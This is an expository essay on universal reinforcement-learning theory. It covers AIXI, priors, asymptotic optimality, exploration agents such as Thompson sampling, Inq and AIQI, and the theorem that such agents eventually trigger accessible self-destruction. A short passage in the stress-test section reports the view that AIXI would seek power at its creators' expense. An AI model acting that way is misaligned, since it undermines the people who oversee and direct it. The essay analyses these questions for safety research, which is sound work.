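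The usual answer is that any universal computer can run an interpreter for any other, so changing the computer changes program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, which enough data will outweigh. Genewein and colleagues report this answer but add that the choice may matter in practice. Sterkenburg stresses that for any particular sequence, two choices of computer can give probabilities that differ by an arbitrarily large factor. In the case of the car, a single bit is enough to change the decision, and driving slowly produces no data that could correct it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes an extreme case, a "dogmatic" prior under which the agent is almost sure that it will never get any reward again if it departs from some arbitrary policy.

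Ebtekar and colleagues suggest giving the computer access to everything the designer knows. A program that prints *Hamlet* is long if it has to contain the text, but very short if it can look the play up. They measure program length with such lookups allowed, so the prior favours whatever a short program can produce from the designer's knowledge. An agent with access to accident records would have little need to guess whether wrecks are permanent. For prediction, they prove that, up to a fixed constant, any rival can beat their method only to the extent that the rival's code contains additional information about the data. The theorem concerns predictors, which do not affect what they see, so it does not settle how an agent should act near a trap that the records don't cover.

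Some programs stop producing output. No algorithm can identify all of them in advance, so the formal version of the mixture has to include them, and its probabilities for the next observation may add up to less than 1. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) discusses an interpretation on which the missing probability is the agent's chance of death. In one example, action 1 gives a reward of 1 at each step, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. With a discount factor of one half, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth only two thirds. The general setting can therefore represent death as the end of the interaction, without a "destroyed" state. However, Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches any real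 chance of death, and they consider it equally natural to treat it as ignorance.

The universal prior can also be defended without assuming that nature is computable. Sterkenburg considers restricting the predictors instead, on the grounds that people can only use computable methods. A mixture of predictors does almost as well as any predictor in it, on every possible sequence. A prediction's loss can be measured as the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so a fifty-fifty guess loses 1 bit. If a predictor has a weight of $2^{-1000}$, the mixture's total loss is never more than 1,000 bits above that predictor's, however long the sequence is.

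Sterkenburg does not think this defence succeeds, because a mixture of all computable predictors is not computable, so people could not use it. The defence faces another difficulty when applied to agents. Predictors all see the same sequence, so one can compare their scores afterwards, but an agent that has driven off a cliff cannot go back and collect the rewards of a policy that would have stayed on the road. The premise that nature is computable therefore matters more for the theory of agents than for the theory of prediction.

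### As an upper limit on ability

Researchers today use this setting for different purposes, some of which require much stronger claims than others. In their DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues use it to describe how capable a machine could possibly be. Their scale of AI systems starts at human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI). Next comes artificial superintelligence (ASI), which should at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The scale ends at universal AI, which they define through AIXI and which real systems could only approach from below.

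The scale rests on a measure that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. An agent's score is its average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\, V^{\pi}_{\nu} .$$

AIXI maximises this weighted average before it has any experience, so no agent can score higher. The result follows directly from the definitions and holds whether or not anyone can build AIXI. Treating it as a limit on real machines also requires accepting that the tasks people care about are computable and that this average is a good measure of ability.

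The averaging claim is more doubtful. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that average performance over all computable worlds may not be the relevant measure for systems meant to be useful in this one. They also note that a specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, and that AIXI overtakes it only when the set is broad enough. Their report is also not an independent endorsement of the theory, since Hutter and Legg are among its fourteen authors.

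An upper limit on ability has little direct relevance to the dispute about safe exploration. The limit concerns how much reward an agent could earn on average, and a real agent far below it might be either reckless or cautious.

### As a prediction about future systems

AIXI Labs, a safety research organisation that started in July 2026, said in its announcement that it believes agents which learn continually by reinforcement over long periods "converge towards some version of AIXI" as they become more powerful. If this is right, theorems about AIXI and related agents roughly predict how advanced systems will behave. The founders say the claim needs a more rigorous basis, and they are unsure what path the convergence would take or how close it would come. Their open questions include how limits on computation and model size affect a system's preference for simple explanations.

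For the prediction to hold, trained systems would have to weigh possible environments roughly as the universal prior does and choose actions that maximise long-run reward under those weights. The first condition has some support. Ebtekar, who works at AIXI Labs, and his co-authors cite a proof that a disproportionate share of a wide neural network's possible settings produce functions that much narrower networks could also compute. A network that fits its training data is therefore more likely to have learned a fairly simple function. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained a network on the output of random programs to approximate Solomonoff's method of prediction. But Ebtekar and his co-authors say it is not yet known whether the bias toward simplicity extends to all short programs or what it means for practical training.

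The evidence for the second condition is weaker. Genewein and colleagues suggest that combining a large pretrained predictor with explicit planning could produce a general agent similar to AIXI. They consider it an open question how far today's agents do this, and describe their theoretical arguments for pushing current methods to superintelligence as "neither complete nor conclusive".

A commenter on the AIXI Labs announcement found it plausible that one can define a series of ever more powerful agents that approaches something like AIXI, but saw little reason to think popular training methods will produce such a series. Developers mostly train a model on existing data and then apply reinforcement learning in short episodes with a fairly secure source of reward. They use reward to bring about behaviour they want, whereas AIXI's reward is the quantity it maximises. AIXI is also incomputable,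 so any real system could at best approximate it.

The organisation does not want to make the prediction come true. In the same discussion, someone replying on its behalf said it will not advocate reinforcement learning to make language models more like AIXI, "and if anything we will be advocating against it".

### As a stress test for safety claims

A researcher can doubt that real systems will resemble AIXI and still use the general setting to test proposals for making agents safe. AIXI Labs sees the central problem as how to teach an agent to act competently and somewhat independently on people's behalf without corrupting the teaching process. It argues that the ergodicity assumptions in textbooks miss this problem completely, because the problem "hinges on generalization around traps". Cole Wyeth, one of the founders, provisionally holds what the announcement calls a "modest stance".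 On this view, no model simpler than AIXI is rich enough to show what makes superintelligence hard to align, so AIXI is the minimal one. The essay series *AIXI Agent foundations* similarly proposes to state the model's known shortcomings rigorously within the theory of AIXI and to repair them there where possible.

The word "minimal" is open to challenge. "Heaven or Hell", the example in which one of two actions is disastrous forever, is a finite-state MDP that already contains a trap. But it gives the agent no way to infer which action is disastrous. A model of generalisation around traps also needs related experiences that carry information about the danger, such as warnings, near misses or damage to other machines. This requires an environment much richer than two states, but it does not obviously require admitting every computable environment. A large class of environments with finitely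 many hidden states might be enough, if its designer could justify leaving out the rest. The founders of AIXI Labs write that they would study efficient and provably correct algorithms for such classes if they had them, but they consider it too restrictive to require that an algorithm be efficient even in the worst case.

A proof that a method keeps an agent safe in every computable environment would apply to a real agent if the real world is computable and the agent meets the proof's conditions. Nobody would need to list the hazards in advance. Such a proof is more valuable when it covers a wider class of environments.

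If a method instead fails in some computable environment, how much that matters depends on the environment. For any agent that runs a fixed program without randomness, there is a computable environment where it never earns any reward, because the environment contains a copy of the program, computes the agent's next action, and rewards only the other actions. Lattimore and Hutter reply that this environment is roughly as complex as the agent itself, and that the world does not generally appear to be adversarial in this way. They make an exception for an environment that is itself a learning agent, which could lead to an escalating contest between the two. Failure in such an environment is therefore only a weak reason to worry about a robotic lawnmower, but it is a better reason to worry about a system that trades against competitors who study it.

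Some failures can occur without a contrived environment. Wyeth and Hutter write that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward its creators gave it. This does not establish that a real system would do the same, but anyone who claims that a carefully chosen reward will keep a powerful agent safe has to explain which difference between that agent and AIXI would make it safe.

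Cohen and colleagues use the breadth of the class in another way. In their theorem, the destruction happens in the agent's true environment, which may be quite ordinary. The breadth matters only because the theorem requires the agent to be guaranteed to behave near-optimally across the class. Widening the class makes that guarantee harder to meet, so the theorem covers fewer agents.

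## How an agent can learn in every computable environment

The class of all computable environments contains both versions of the toy car, one where a wrecked car can be replaced and one where it can't. No agent can keep its regret per step near zero in both, because regret compares the agent with a policy that was optimal from the start. Lattimore and Hutter therefore chose a weaker standard, which only requires the agent to do as well as it can from whatever position it has reached.

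### Optimal from here on

A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class $\mathcal{M}$ if, in every environment $\nu$ of the class, the gap $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the same gap vanishes on average over the agent's life so far:

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\left[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<k}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<k})\right] \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty, \text{ with probability } 1.$$

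A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making serious mistakes, but a weakly optimal agent can keep making them forever, as long as they take up a shrinking share of its time.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-armed bandit, the problem of choosing between two slot machines. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and action 0 does so with probability 1/3, so the optimal policy always takes action 1 and has a value of 2/3. The strong standard requires the agent's probability of taking action 1 to approach 1, while the weak standard requires only that the share of steps on which it takes action 1 approaches 1. An agent that takes action 0 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and action 1 otherwise, meets only the weak standard. It makes 20 wrong choices in the first million steps, but with a discount factor of 0.99, each one lowers the value at that step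 by at least 0.003, however late it comes.

Both definitions measure the gap from the current history $h_{<t}$, so an agent already in a trap counts as optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) points out that an agent that destroys itself on the first step and receives nothing afterwards is asymptotically optimal in that environment. Lattimore and Hutter think this flaw is unavoidable for agents that learn in non-ergodic environments.

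In the car example, always driving fast meets the strong standard in both versions. If a wrecked car can be replaced, driving fast is the best policy. If wrecks are permanent, driving slowly would be better until the first wreck, but after that every policy is worth zero, so the gap between driving fast and the best policy is zero.

### Why occasional random actions are not enough

The simplest way to explore is to take a random action with some small probability and otherwise take the action that looks best. If that probability is $1/t$ at step $t$, the agent explores about 14 times in its first million steps and never stops exploring. This is enough for strong optimality in the bandit.

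This exploration is not enough in every computable environment, because some events are too rare. Cohen and colleagues mention dynamics that are visible only once every $2^t$ steps. Suppose a door opens only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and an agent that walks through it earns high rewards from then on. The agent explores at step $2^n$ with probability $2^{-n}$, and these probabilities add up to 1 over its infinite life. If it has missed every opening in the first thousand steps, the chance that it will ever explore when the door is open is about 1 in 500.

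Exploring more often doesn't solve the problem. An agent that explores with probability $1/\log t$ at step $t$ will eventually find this door, but it may never find one that opens at steps 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where each number is the square of the last. For any computable schedule of exploration probabilities that falls to zero, some computable environment has a door that opens too rarely for the agent to be sure of finding it.

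An agent that misses a rare door violates only the strong standard, because with a fixed effective horizon it loses value only when an opening is near, and the share of time when this happens shrinks toward zero. Exploring by random single steps also fails the weak standard, because some rewards require a long run of unusual actions. In an environment adapted from Lattimore and Hutter's proofs, "up" always gives a reward of one half, while "down" gives nothing until the agent has chosen it 29 times in a row. After that, every further "down" gives a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, going down from the start has a value of about 0.75, against 0.5 for going up. An agent that explores with probability $1/t$ has less than one chance in $10^{29}$ of ever completing the run by exploration after step 10, so its value almost certainly stays at 0.5.

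Lattimore and Hutter used this kind of environment to prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal under any computable discount function. In the first environment, "down" never leads to a reward. Each run of 29 downs lowers the policy's value to 3/8 or less, so a strongly asymptotically optimal policy must make its last such run before some step $T$. A deterministic policy has only one possible future in this environment, which fixes $T$. The second environment is the same except that a run of 29 downs after step $T$ unlocks the reward of 1. The policy's history is the same in both environments, so it never unlocks the reward and its value stays at least one quarter below optimal forever.

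A randomised policy can avoid this result. Its probability of starting a run can fall to zero while it still makes infinitely many runs, so there is no last run for the second environment to exploit.

In the same paper, Lattimore and Hutter show that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal, because an environment that contains a copy of the agent's program can withhold every reward. They also show that if the discount function is $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal, computable or not. Under this function, half of the remaining weight at step $t$ always lies beyond step $2t$, so an agent at step one million still places half its weight on rewards more than a million steps away. Tests on that scale would take up a fixed fraction of the agent's life.

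With geometric discounting, a weakly optimal agent does exist for deterministic computable environments. It goes through a list of these environments and acts as if the first one consistent with its history were the true one. At step $t$ it also starts, with probability $1/t$, a burst of about $\log t$ random actions. The bursts grow longer, so every run of actions that matters within the agent's horizon eventually comes up, but they take up only about 100 of the first million steps.

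### Acting on a randomly drawn environment

Thompson sampling explores more purposefully. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. In the car example with equal weights, AIXI drives slowly forever. A Thompson sampler draws the replaceable version about half the time and then drives fast, so it soon learns which version it is in, but it wrecks the car in the process.

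Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that Thompson sampling works in any countable class of environments that contains the true one. The true environment's weight does not fall to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and learns the results of the optimal policy. An environment that wrongly predicts something better also keeps its weight until the agent draws it, tests the prediction and finds it false.

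Their theorem concerns a third standard, optimality in mean. The expected gap must vanish:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\right] \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty .$$

This criterion allows infinitely many bad mistakes if their probability tends to zero. It neither implies weak optimality nor follows from it. Cohen and colleagues' 2020 paper lists Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but Leike and colleagues left open whether it is.

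A counterexample shows that Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. In it, a valuable path may open after some unknown step, and the agent needs two particular actions in a row to take it. In the true environment the path never opens. The agent can never rule out a later opening, so it keeps drawing environments in which the path is open. Each time, it takes the first action and then the second, although turning back after the first would be better. With a discount factor of 0.99, its value at that point is about 0.005 below the optimum, and this happens infinitely often.

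The guarantee doesn't include a convergence rate, and Leike and colleagues think rates are probably impossible for classes this large. Their regret theorem, which also gives no rate, shows that average regret tends to zero for any agent that is optimal in mean, provided that the environment lets the agent recover from its mistakes and the discount function is well behaved. The recovery condition is very strong under geometric discounting, because the agent's horizon doesn't grow and it would have to recover faster and faster as time passed.

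An agent can also lose a lot of reward by testing every possible source of higher reward. In another example by Leike and colleagues, one slot machine reliably pays slightly less than 1. One of $n$ other machines pays exactly 1, but the agent doesn't know which, and the rest pay nothing. With 1,000 unknown machines, a discount factor of 0.99 and a reliable payout of 0.991, the best policy under the agent's own prior is to stay with the reliable machine, which loses 9 units of reward over 1,000 steps. By Leike and colleagues' formula, the Thompson sampler loses about 500.

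### Exploring when there is something to learn

An agent can also choose its explorations by how much it expects to learn from them. If it has weights $w(\nu \mid h_{<t})$ and then experiences the further history $h'$, its information gain is

$$\mathrm{IG}(h' \mid h_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_{<t}h') \log \frac{w(\nu \mid h_{<t}h')}{w(\nu \mid h_{<t})} .$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the weights have not changed. With equal weights on the two versions of the car, finding out whether a wreck is permanent yields 1 bit. Driving slowly yields nothing. A plan to drive fast for 300 steps, or until a wreck, has about a 95 per cent chance of showing whether a wreck is permanent, so its expected gain is about 0.95 bits.

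A Bayesian agent can't predict which way its weights will move, because if it could, it would already have moved them. But it can predict that a particular experiment will move them in some direction, which is enough for it to make plans.

BayesExp, an agent that Lattimore and Hutter introduced and Leike later revised, normally maximises expected reward as AIXI does. John Aslanides's *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, describes how it decides when to explore instead. While maximising reward, the agent calculates how much it could expect to learn by exploring for one effective horizon. If the expected gain exceeds a threshold, it explores for that long. The threshold falls to zero over time, so the agent eventually explores if there is still something worthwhile to learn.

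BayesExp is weakly optimal if its effective horizon grows more slowly than the number of steps it has taken. Each time it starts a burst of exploration, it commits to exploring for a whole horizon, and its value may be far below the optimum during that time. Cohen and colleagues' 2019 agent, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq), avoids such commitments by deciding at random at every step whether to explore.

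Inq considers "expeditions" of every length $m$, each of them the $m$-step plan with the highest expected information gain. It also considers continuing the expeditions that it could have started up to $m-1$ steps ago. It takes the next action of any one of these with probability

$$\rho = \min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\, V^{\mathrm{IG}}\right\},$$

where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the expedition's expected information gain from its starting point and $\eta$ is a constant. Otherwise it maximises expected reward. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. There are $m$ possible stages of an $m$-step expedition, which together get at most $1/(m(m+1))$, and these amounts add up to 1 over all lengths.

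Suppose the agent in the rare-door example has only one thing left to learn, which is whether the door leads somewhere good. It gives this a weight of 1 per cent, and one action when the door is open would settle the question. The expected information gain is then about 0.08 bits. With $\eta = 1$, the one-step expedition alone therefore gives Inq about an 8 per cent chance of trying the door each time it opens, and longer expeditions add to this. That 8 per cent stays the same until Inq tries the door, whereas an agent on a $1/t$ schedule explores less over time, however much it still has to learn.

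### Why the exploration dies away

Strong optimality also requires Inq's exploration to fade, and the reason it fades lies in the prior. Over a series of expeditions, the logarithms of the changes in an environment's weight add up to the logarithm of the total change. A weight can never exceed 1, so this sum is at most $\log(1/w(\nu))$. Averaging over the prior gives a limit on all that the agent can expect to learn:

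$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{total information gain}\right] \;\leq\; \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu) \log \frac{1}{w(\nu)} = \mathrm{Ent}(w).$$

The right side is the entropy of the prior, which measures the agent's initial uncertainty. If the two versions of the car have equal weights, the entropy is 1 bit. An agent whose prior has an entropy of 10 bits can expect to make at most 1,000 separate expeditions that are each expected to yield at least 0.01 bits of information.

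With infinitely many environments, the entropy may be infinite, in which case the argument gives no limit. Inq therefore uses the weights $2^{-K(\nu)(1+\varepsilon)}$, rescaled to add up to 1, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. These weights fall slightly faster than AIXI's as program length increases, which makes the entropy finite.

Because of this limit, every exploration probability falls to zero as the information runs out. These probabilities are proportional to the information Inq expects from the most informative expedition of each length. Once even those expeditions are uninformative, Inq must already predict the results of every course of action accurately over any fixed number of steps. It can then choose an almost optimal course, and it rarely departs from that course to explore. Cohen and colleagues were the first to show that strong optimality is possible in the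 class of all computable environments, including those with randomness.

The bound behind this argument is extremely loose. The entropy bounds the expected gain averaged over the prior, but for one particular environment $\mu$ this bound must be divided by $w(\mu)$. If the shortest program for the true environment is 100 bits long, the bound becomes about $10^{30}$ times larger. Long expeditions are also rare. Inq must choose an expedition again at each of its $m$ steps to complete it, so it completes a given ten-step expedition with a probability below one in $10^{30}$. This doesn't matter in the limit, because the agent has infinitely many opportunities.

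The proof also needs a bounded effective horizon, as under geometric discounting. If the horizon kept growing, the agent might come to care about distant consequences faster than it could learn about them. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in this class. They also note that no computable policy, deterministic or stochastic, can be strongly optimal in this class. They have no bound on Inq's regret.

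The exploration method could still be tested with a manageable set of environments. A computable version of Inq did about as well as BayesExp in simulated grids with one reward dispenser, which paid out on 75 per cent of visits. It matched Thompson sampling on a 10 by 10 grid and beat it on a 20 by 20 grid. The agents could plan only six steps ahead, so the Thompson sampler moved at random when it drew an environment with a distant dispenser. The results support using information gain to guide exploration in practice, but exploring these grids well only means visiting new squares, so they are a poor test of learning in general environments.

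With a narrower class of environments, exploration can be much simpler, and there can be a limit on how long the agent performs poorly. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) considers an agent that faces one of finitely many deterministic environments. Like UCRL2, the agent acts on the most promising environment that fits its experience, and it switches to another only when its experience contradicts that one. With 1,000 environments and a discount factor of 0.99, the paper's bound implies that the agent falls short of the optimal value by more than 1 per cent of the maximum on at most about 460,000 steps. The bound grows in proportion to the number of environments, so it gives no limit for an infinite class.

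### AIQI and the price of a constant exploration rate

Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all maintain models of the environment. Many practical systems are instead "model-free", meaning they learn directly how much reward to expect from each action. Kim and Lee's AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction) is the first model-free agent proven to be near-optimal in general environments.

AIQI predicts the return of each action it could take now, meaning the discounted reward it would collect over the next $H$ steps. It predicts with a Bayesian mixture of many return-predictors. The agent doesn't learn an action's true return until $H$ steps later, so it cannot update on each return immediately. It therefore runs $N$ predictors in rotation, each of which uses the returns from every $N$th step. The agent takes a random action with a fixed probability $\tau$, and otherwise takes the action with the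 highest predicted return.

The agent explores at this constant rate, $\tau$, instead of calculating information gain. If it has $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, any particular sequence of $L$ actions has a probability of at least $(\tau/|\mathcal{A}|)^L$, however old the agent is. So even if a door opens ever more rarely, the agent's minimum chance of trying it when it opens doesn't shrink. Kim and Lee use this lower bound to show that the predictions become accurate even for sequences of actions that the agent rarely takes.

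But random actions that never stop also never stop costing reward, so AIQI does not reach the optimum in the bandit, let alone in every environment. Rounding the returns and cutting them off after $H$ steps add further errors. Kim and Lee prove that for any chosen tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, suitable settings give

$$\limsup_{t \to \infty}\; \left[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\right] \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{with probability } 1 .$$

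The gap eventually stays below any level above $\varepsilon$, but it may not shrink to zero. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.05, the theorem's settings allow at most one random action per 20,000 steps on average. They also require returns measured over nearly 1,000 steps and more than 1,400 predictors. The proof does not establish how long the gap takes to become small, and it covers only geometric or faster discounting.

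The theorem assumes a "grain of truth", meaning that the mixture contains the correct return-predictor. This is hard to arrange because AIQI's future rewards depend on its future actions, which depend on its predictions. The correct predictor must therefore describe an agent whose mixture includes that predictor. Including all computable predictors is not enough, because an agent that mixes them all is generally not computable.

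Kim and Lee solve this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. It sometimes answers at random, which prevents contradictions when a program tries to do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If AIQI mixes all the predictors that a program with access to the oracle can estimate, the correct one is among them. Leike's earlier work showed that a class with a grain of truth can be "limit computable", meaning that a program can produce approximations that eventually settle on the right answer, although nobody can generally tell when they have settled.

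When AIQI learns from another agent's record, it also has a weakness that AIXI lacks. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for completing a long sequence of correct actions and 0.2 for giving up at the first step. If the other agent completed only a tenth of the sequences it started, its average reward for starting was 0.1, so AIQI gives up, even though it could have completed the sequence itself. AIXI learns the optimal policy from such records whenever any policy can learn it.

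Kim and Lee also built a computable approximation and ran it on a version of rock-paper-scissors, a simplified form of poker and a 4 by 4 grid. Its rate of random actions levelled off at 1 in 100, and it used only as many predictors as there were steps in the return. The theorem requires more predictors than that, so its guarantee does not cover the program they ran.

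## Why such an agent eventually tries every action, including fatal ones

An agent that must eventually do well in every computable environment can never permanently stop experimenting, because some environment in the class always rewards one more experiment. Leike argued informally in 2016 that such an agent must therefore walk into every trap, in case there is something valuable inside. Cohen and colleagues proved a formal version in 2020, with precise conditions under which the exploration ends badly.

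Theorists already knew that agents designed for low regret in ergodic MDPs fall into traps in environments that have them. Cohen and colleagues consider their result more substantial because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker goal than low regret, yet pursuing it still leads the agent into a trap.

### An unlabelled switch

In the toy car example where wrecks are permanent, suppose an unlabelled switch on the dashboard replaces the "fast" option. Driving slowly is safe and still gives a reward of 0.8 per step. Pressing the switch gives no reward for that step and has a 1 per cent chance of wrecking the car. The best policy is never to press it, but the agent doesn't know this.

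Suppose the agent presses the switch 22 times, gets nothing, and drives slowly from then on. A second environment behaves exactly like the first until the 23rd press, and from that press on gives a reward of 1 at every step. The agent sees the same things in both environments up to the 23rd press, so it also stops at 22 in the second. Its value there stays at 0.8 forever, although one more press would raise it to 1. Because this gap of 0.2 never closes, the agent is not asymptotically optimal.

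The same argument applies to an agent that stops after 23 presses or after a million. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep pressing the switch for as long as the car works. The car survives each press with probability 0.99, so its chance of surviving 100 presses is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. Its chance of surviving 500 is about 0.7 per cent, and the chance approaches zero as the presses continue.

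The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave a more drastic example in the discussion under Cohen's forum post about the paper, *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*. The agent can never rule out that chopping off its own arm at the next step would bring it maximal reward forever.

### What the theorem says

The general theorem also has to cover dangers that take several steps to reach or exist only in certain circumstances, so Cohen and colleagues define contexts and events. A context is a set of histories, such as all those that leave a robot at the edge of a cliff. It is decidable if a program can always determine whether a history belongs to it. An event is a set of complete, infinite histories, such as all those in which the agent is destroyed.

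An event $E$ is "accessible infinitely often" if the agent keeps getting recognisable chances to bring it about. Formally, there must be a decidable context $\tau$ that occurs infinitely often, a computable deterministic policy $\pi^E$, a number of steps $k$ and a probability $\varepsilon > 0$ such that, in the true environment $\mu$,

$$\mathrm{P}^{\pi^E}_{\mu}\left(h_{<t+k} \in E \mid h_{<t}\right) > \varepsilon \quad \text{whenever } h_{<t} \in \tau .$$

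In words, following $\pi^E$ for $k$ steps from the context would cause the event with probability above $\varepsilon$. For the car, the context is "the car still works", the policy is to press the switch, $k$ is 1, and $\varepsilon$ can be just below 0.01. If no such combination exists, the event "becomes inaccessible".

The theorem also needs an assumption about the true environment, which the paper calls No Heaven:

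$$\limsup_{t \to \infty} V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) < 1 \quad \text{with probability } 1 .$$

This means that no course of action has a value that keeps returning arbitrarily close to 1, the maximum. The car meets the assumption because its value never exceeds 0.8. The assumption allows single rewards of 1 to occur infinitely often, and excludes only near-maximal rewards over nearly all of the agent's effective horizon. If people decided to give an agent such rewards forever, and had designed it to recognise this, it could stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues say would basically amount to freezing its policy.

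By the main theorem, if the true environment satisfies No Heaven and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then any event $E$ will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. When $E$ is the agent's destruction, the paper calls the second outcome incapacitation.

Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave destruction undefined. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. For readers who doubt that a precise definition exists, they suggest asking a person at a computer terminal whether the agent seems to have been destroyed. A history then counts as destruction if that person would answer yes with a probability above 0.9. The theorem holds for any of these definitions.

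### The proof

The theorem depends on the paper's Try Everything lemma. According to the lemma, for any computable deterministic policy $\pi$, any decidable context $\mathcal{C}$ that occurs infinitely often, and any number of steps $m$, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow $\pi$ for $m$ consecutive steps from $\mathcal{C}$ infinitely many times.

The proof uses a family of environments like the second one in the switch example. Each environment $\nu^n_m$ copies the true environment $\mu$ until the agent has completed $n$ such runs of $m$ steps. From the last step of the $n$th run onward, the agent is in "heaven", where every reward is 1.

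If the agent has completed exactly $n-1$ runs and is one step short of completing the next, it could enter heaven immediately in $\nu^n_m$, so the optimal value in that environment is 1. The first part of the proof shows that the agent can be in this position only finitely often.

Suppose they occurred infinitely often. The agent must then have declined the last step every time, because taking it once would have raised the count to $n$, and the count can never return to $n-1$. The agent therefore never enters heaven, and everything it sees is consistent with $\mu$. If it chooses at random, it may have had some chance of taking the last step each time, but its chance of ever doing so must have fallen to zero along such a history. Its value in $\nu^n_m$ therefore approaches its value in $\mu$, which is below 1 by some margin under the No Heaven assumption. So the agent falls short of the optimal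 value by a fixed amount infinitely often, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality in $\nu^n_m$.

The second part extends this to runs of any length. For $m = 1$, suppose the agent takes the action exactly $n$ times. Every later occurrence of $\mathcal{C}$ leaves it one step from the heaven of the next environment, $\nu^{n+1}_1$. Since $\mathcal{C}$ occurs infinitely often, this contradicts the first part, so the agent must take the action infinitely often.

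For $m = 2$, the agent completes the first step of the run infinitely often, as just shown. If it completed the second step only $n$ times, it would be one step from the heaven of $\nu^{n+1}_2$ infinitely often, again a contradiction. The same argument extends the result to three steps, and so on to any length.

Proceeding one step at a time matters because the agent discounts the future. With a discount factor of 0.99, a heaven that begins after 200 unrewarded steps is worth only about 0.13 at the start, so an agent with a value of 0.8 would not set out for it. But the agent also has to keep testing for environments where heaven begins after one, two, or three steps. These shorter tests repeatedly bring it to within one step of the distant heaven, and it then has to take that last step.

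The theorem now follows quickly. If destruction stays accessible, the lemma says that the agent follows the destructive policy from the dangerous context infinitely often. Some of these runs may overlap, but infinitely many do not, and the agent survives each of those with a probability of at most $1-\varepsilon$. So

$$\mathrm{P}(\text{no destruction in } N \text{ separate runs}) \leq (1-\varepsilon)^N \to 0 \quad \text{as } N \to \infty .$$

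The same $\varepsilon$ has to apply every time. If the risk halved with each press of the switch, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent and so on, the car would have about a 98 per cent chance of surviving infinitely many presses. This is consistent with the theorem, because the event then counts as inaccessible.

### Where the width of the class enters

Only one step in the proof depends on which environments the class contains. That step requires the class to include the copying environment $\nu^n_m$, because otherwise the agent would be free to do badly there. A program that simulates $\nu^n_m$ has to simulate $\mu$, work out what $\pi$ would do, recognise $\mathcal{C}$ and keep count, so the lemma requires the environment $\mu$ and the policy $\pi$ to be computable and the context $\mathcal{C}$ to be decidable.

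The proof therefore needs far less than all computable environments. It works for any class that contains the true environment and, for every behaviour and every number $n$, a copy of that environment that rewards that behaviour after $n$ tries.

A commenter on Cohen's post objected that the class includes universes whose laws of physics suddenly change tomorrow, and that in real life people know this won't happen, so they can do well without exploring so exhaustively. Cohen replied that people are only "pretty sure" it won't, and that more realistic forms of uncertainty also force a choice between forgoing knowledge and self-destruction. The second claim may be true, but the proof doesn't show it, because it relies entirely on worlds that change their rules after the $n$th try.

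The argument also applies to an agent that only has to come within some tolerance of the optimum, like Kim and Lee's AIQI. The copying environments still rule out neglecting a test, provided that the agent's value in the true environment stays below 1 by more than the tolerance. The car meets this condition with a tolerance of 0.05, because its value of 0.8 is 0.2 below 1.

### Agents that only have to do well on average

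Cohen and colleagues state a similar theorem for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, which only have to approach optimal performance on average over time. This theorem covers fewer dangers, because the dangerous context has to occur "regularly", meaning on a share of steps that doesn't shrink to zero. It covers a cliff edge that the robot reaches on one step in a thousand, but not one that it reaches only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because an agent can neglect opportunities that become increasingly rare and still be weakly asymptotically optimal.

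The published proof of this version has a gap. It shows that the agent cannot regularly be one step short of heaven, then concludes that this happens only finitely often. That doesn't follow, because something can happen infinitely often at ever longer intervals. For tests of a single action, such as pressing the switch, it is enough to show that this doesn't happen regularly. For longer tests, the proof doesn't rule out that the agent starts them ever more rarely and always stops before finishing, losing nothing on average.

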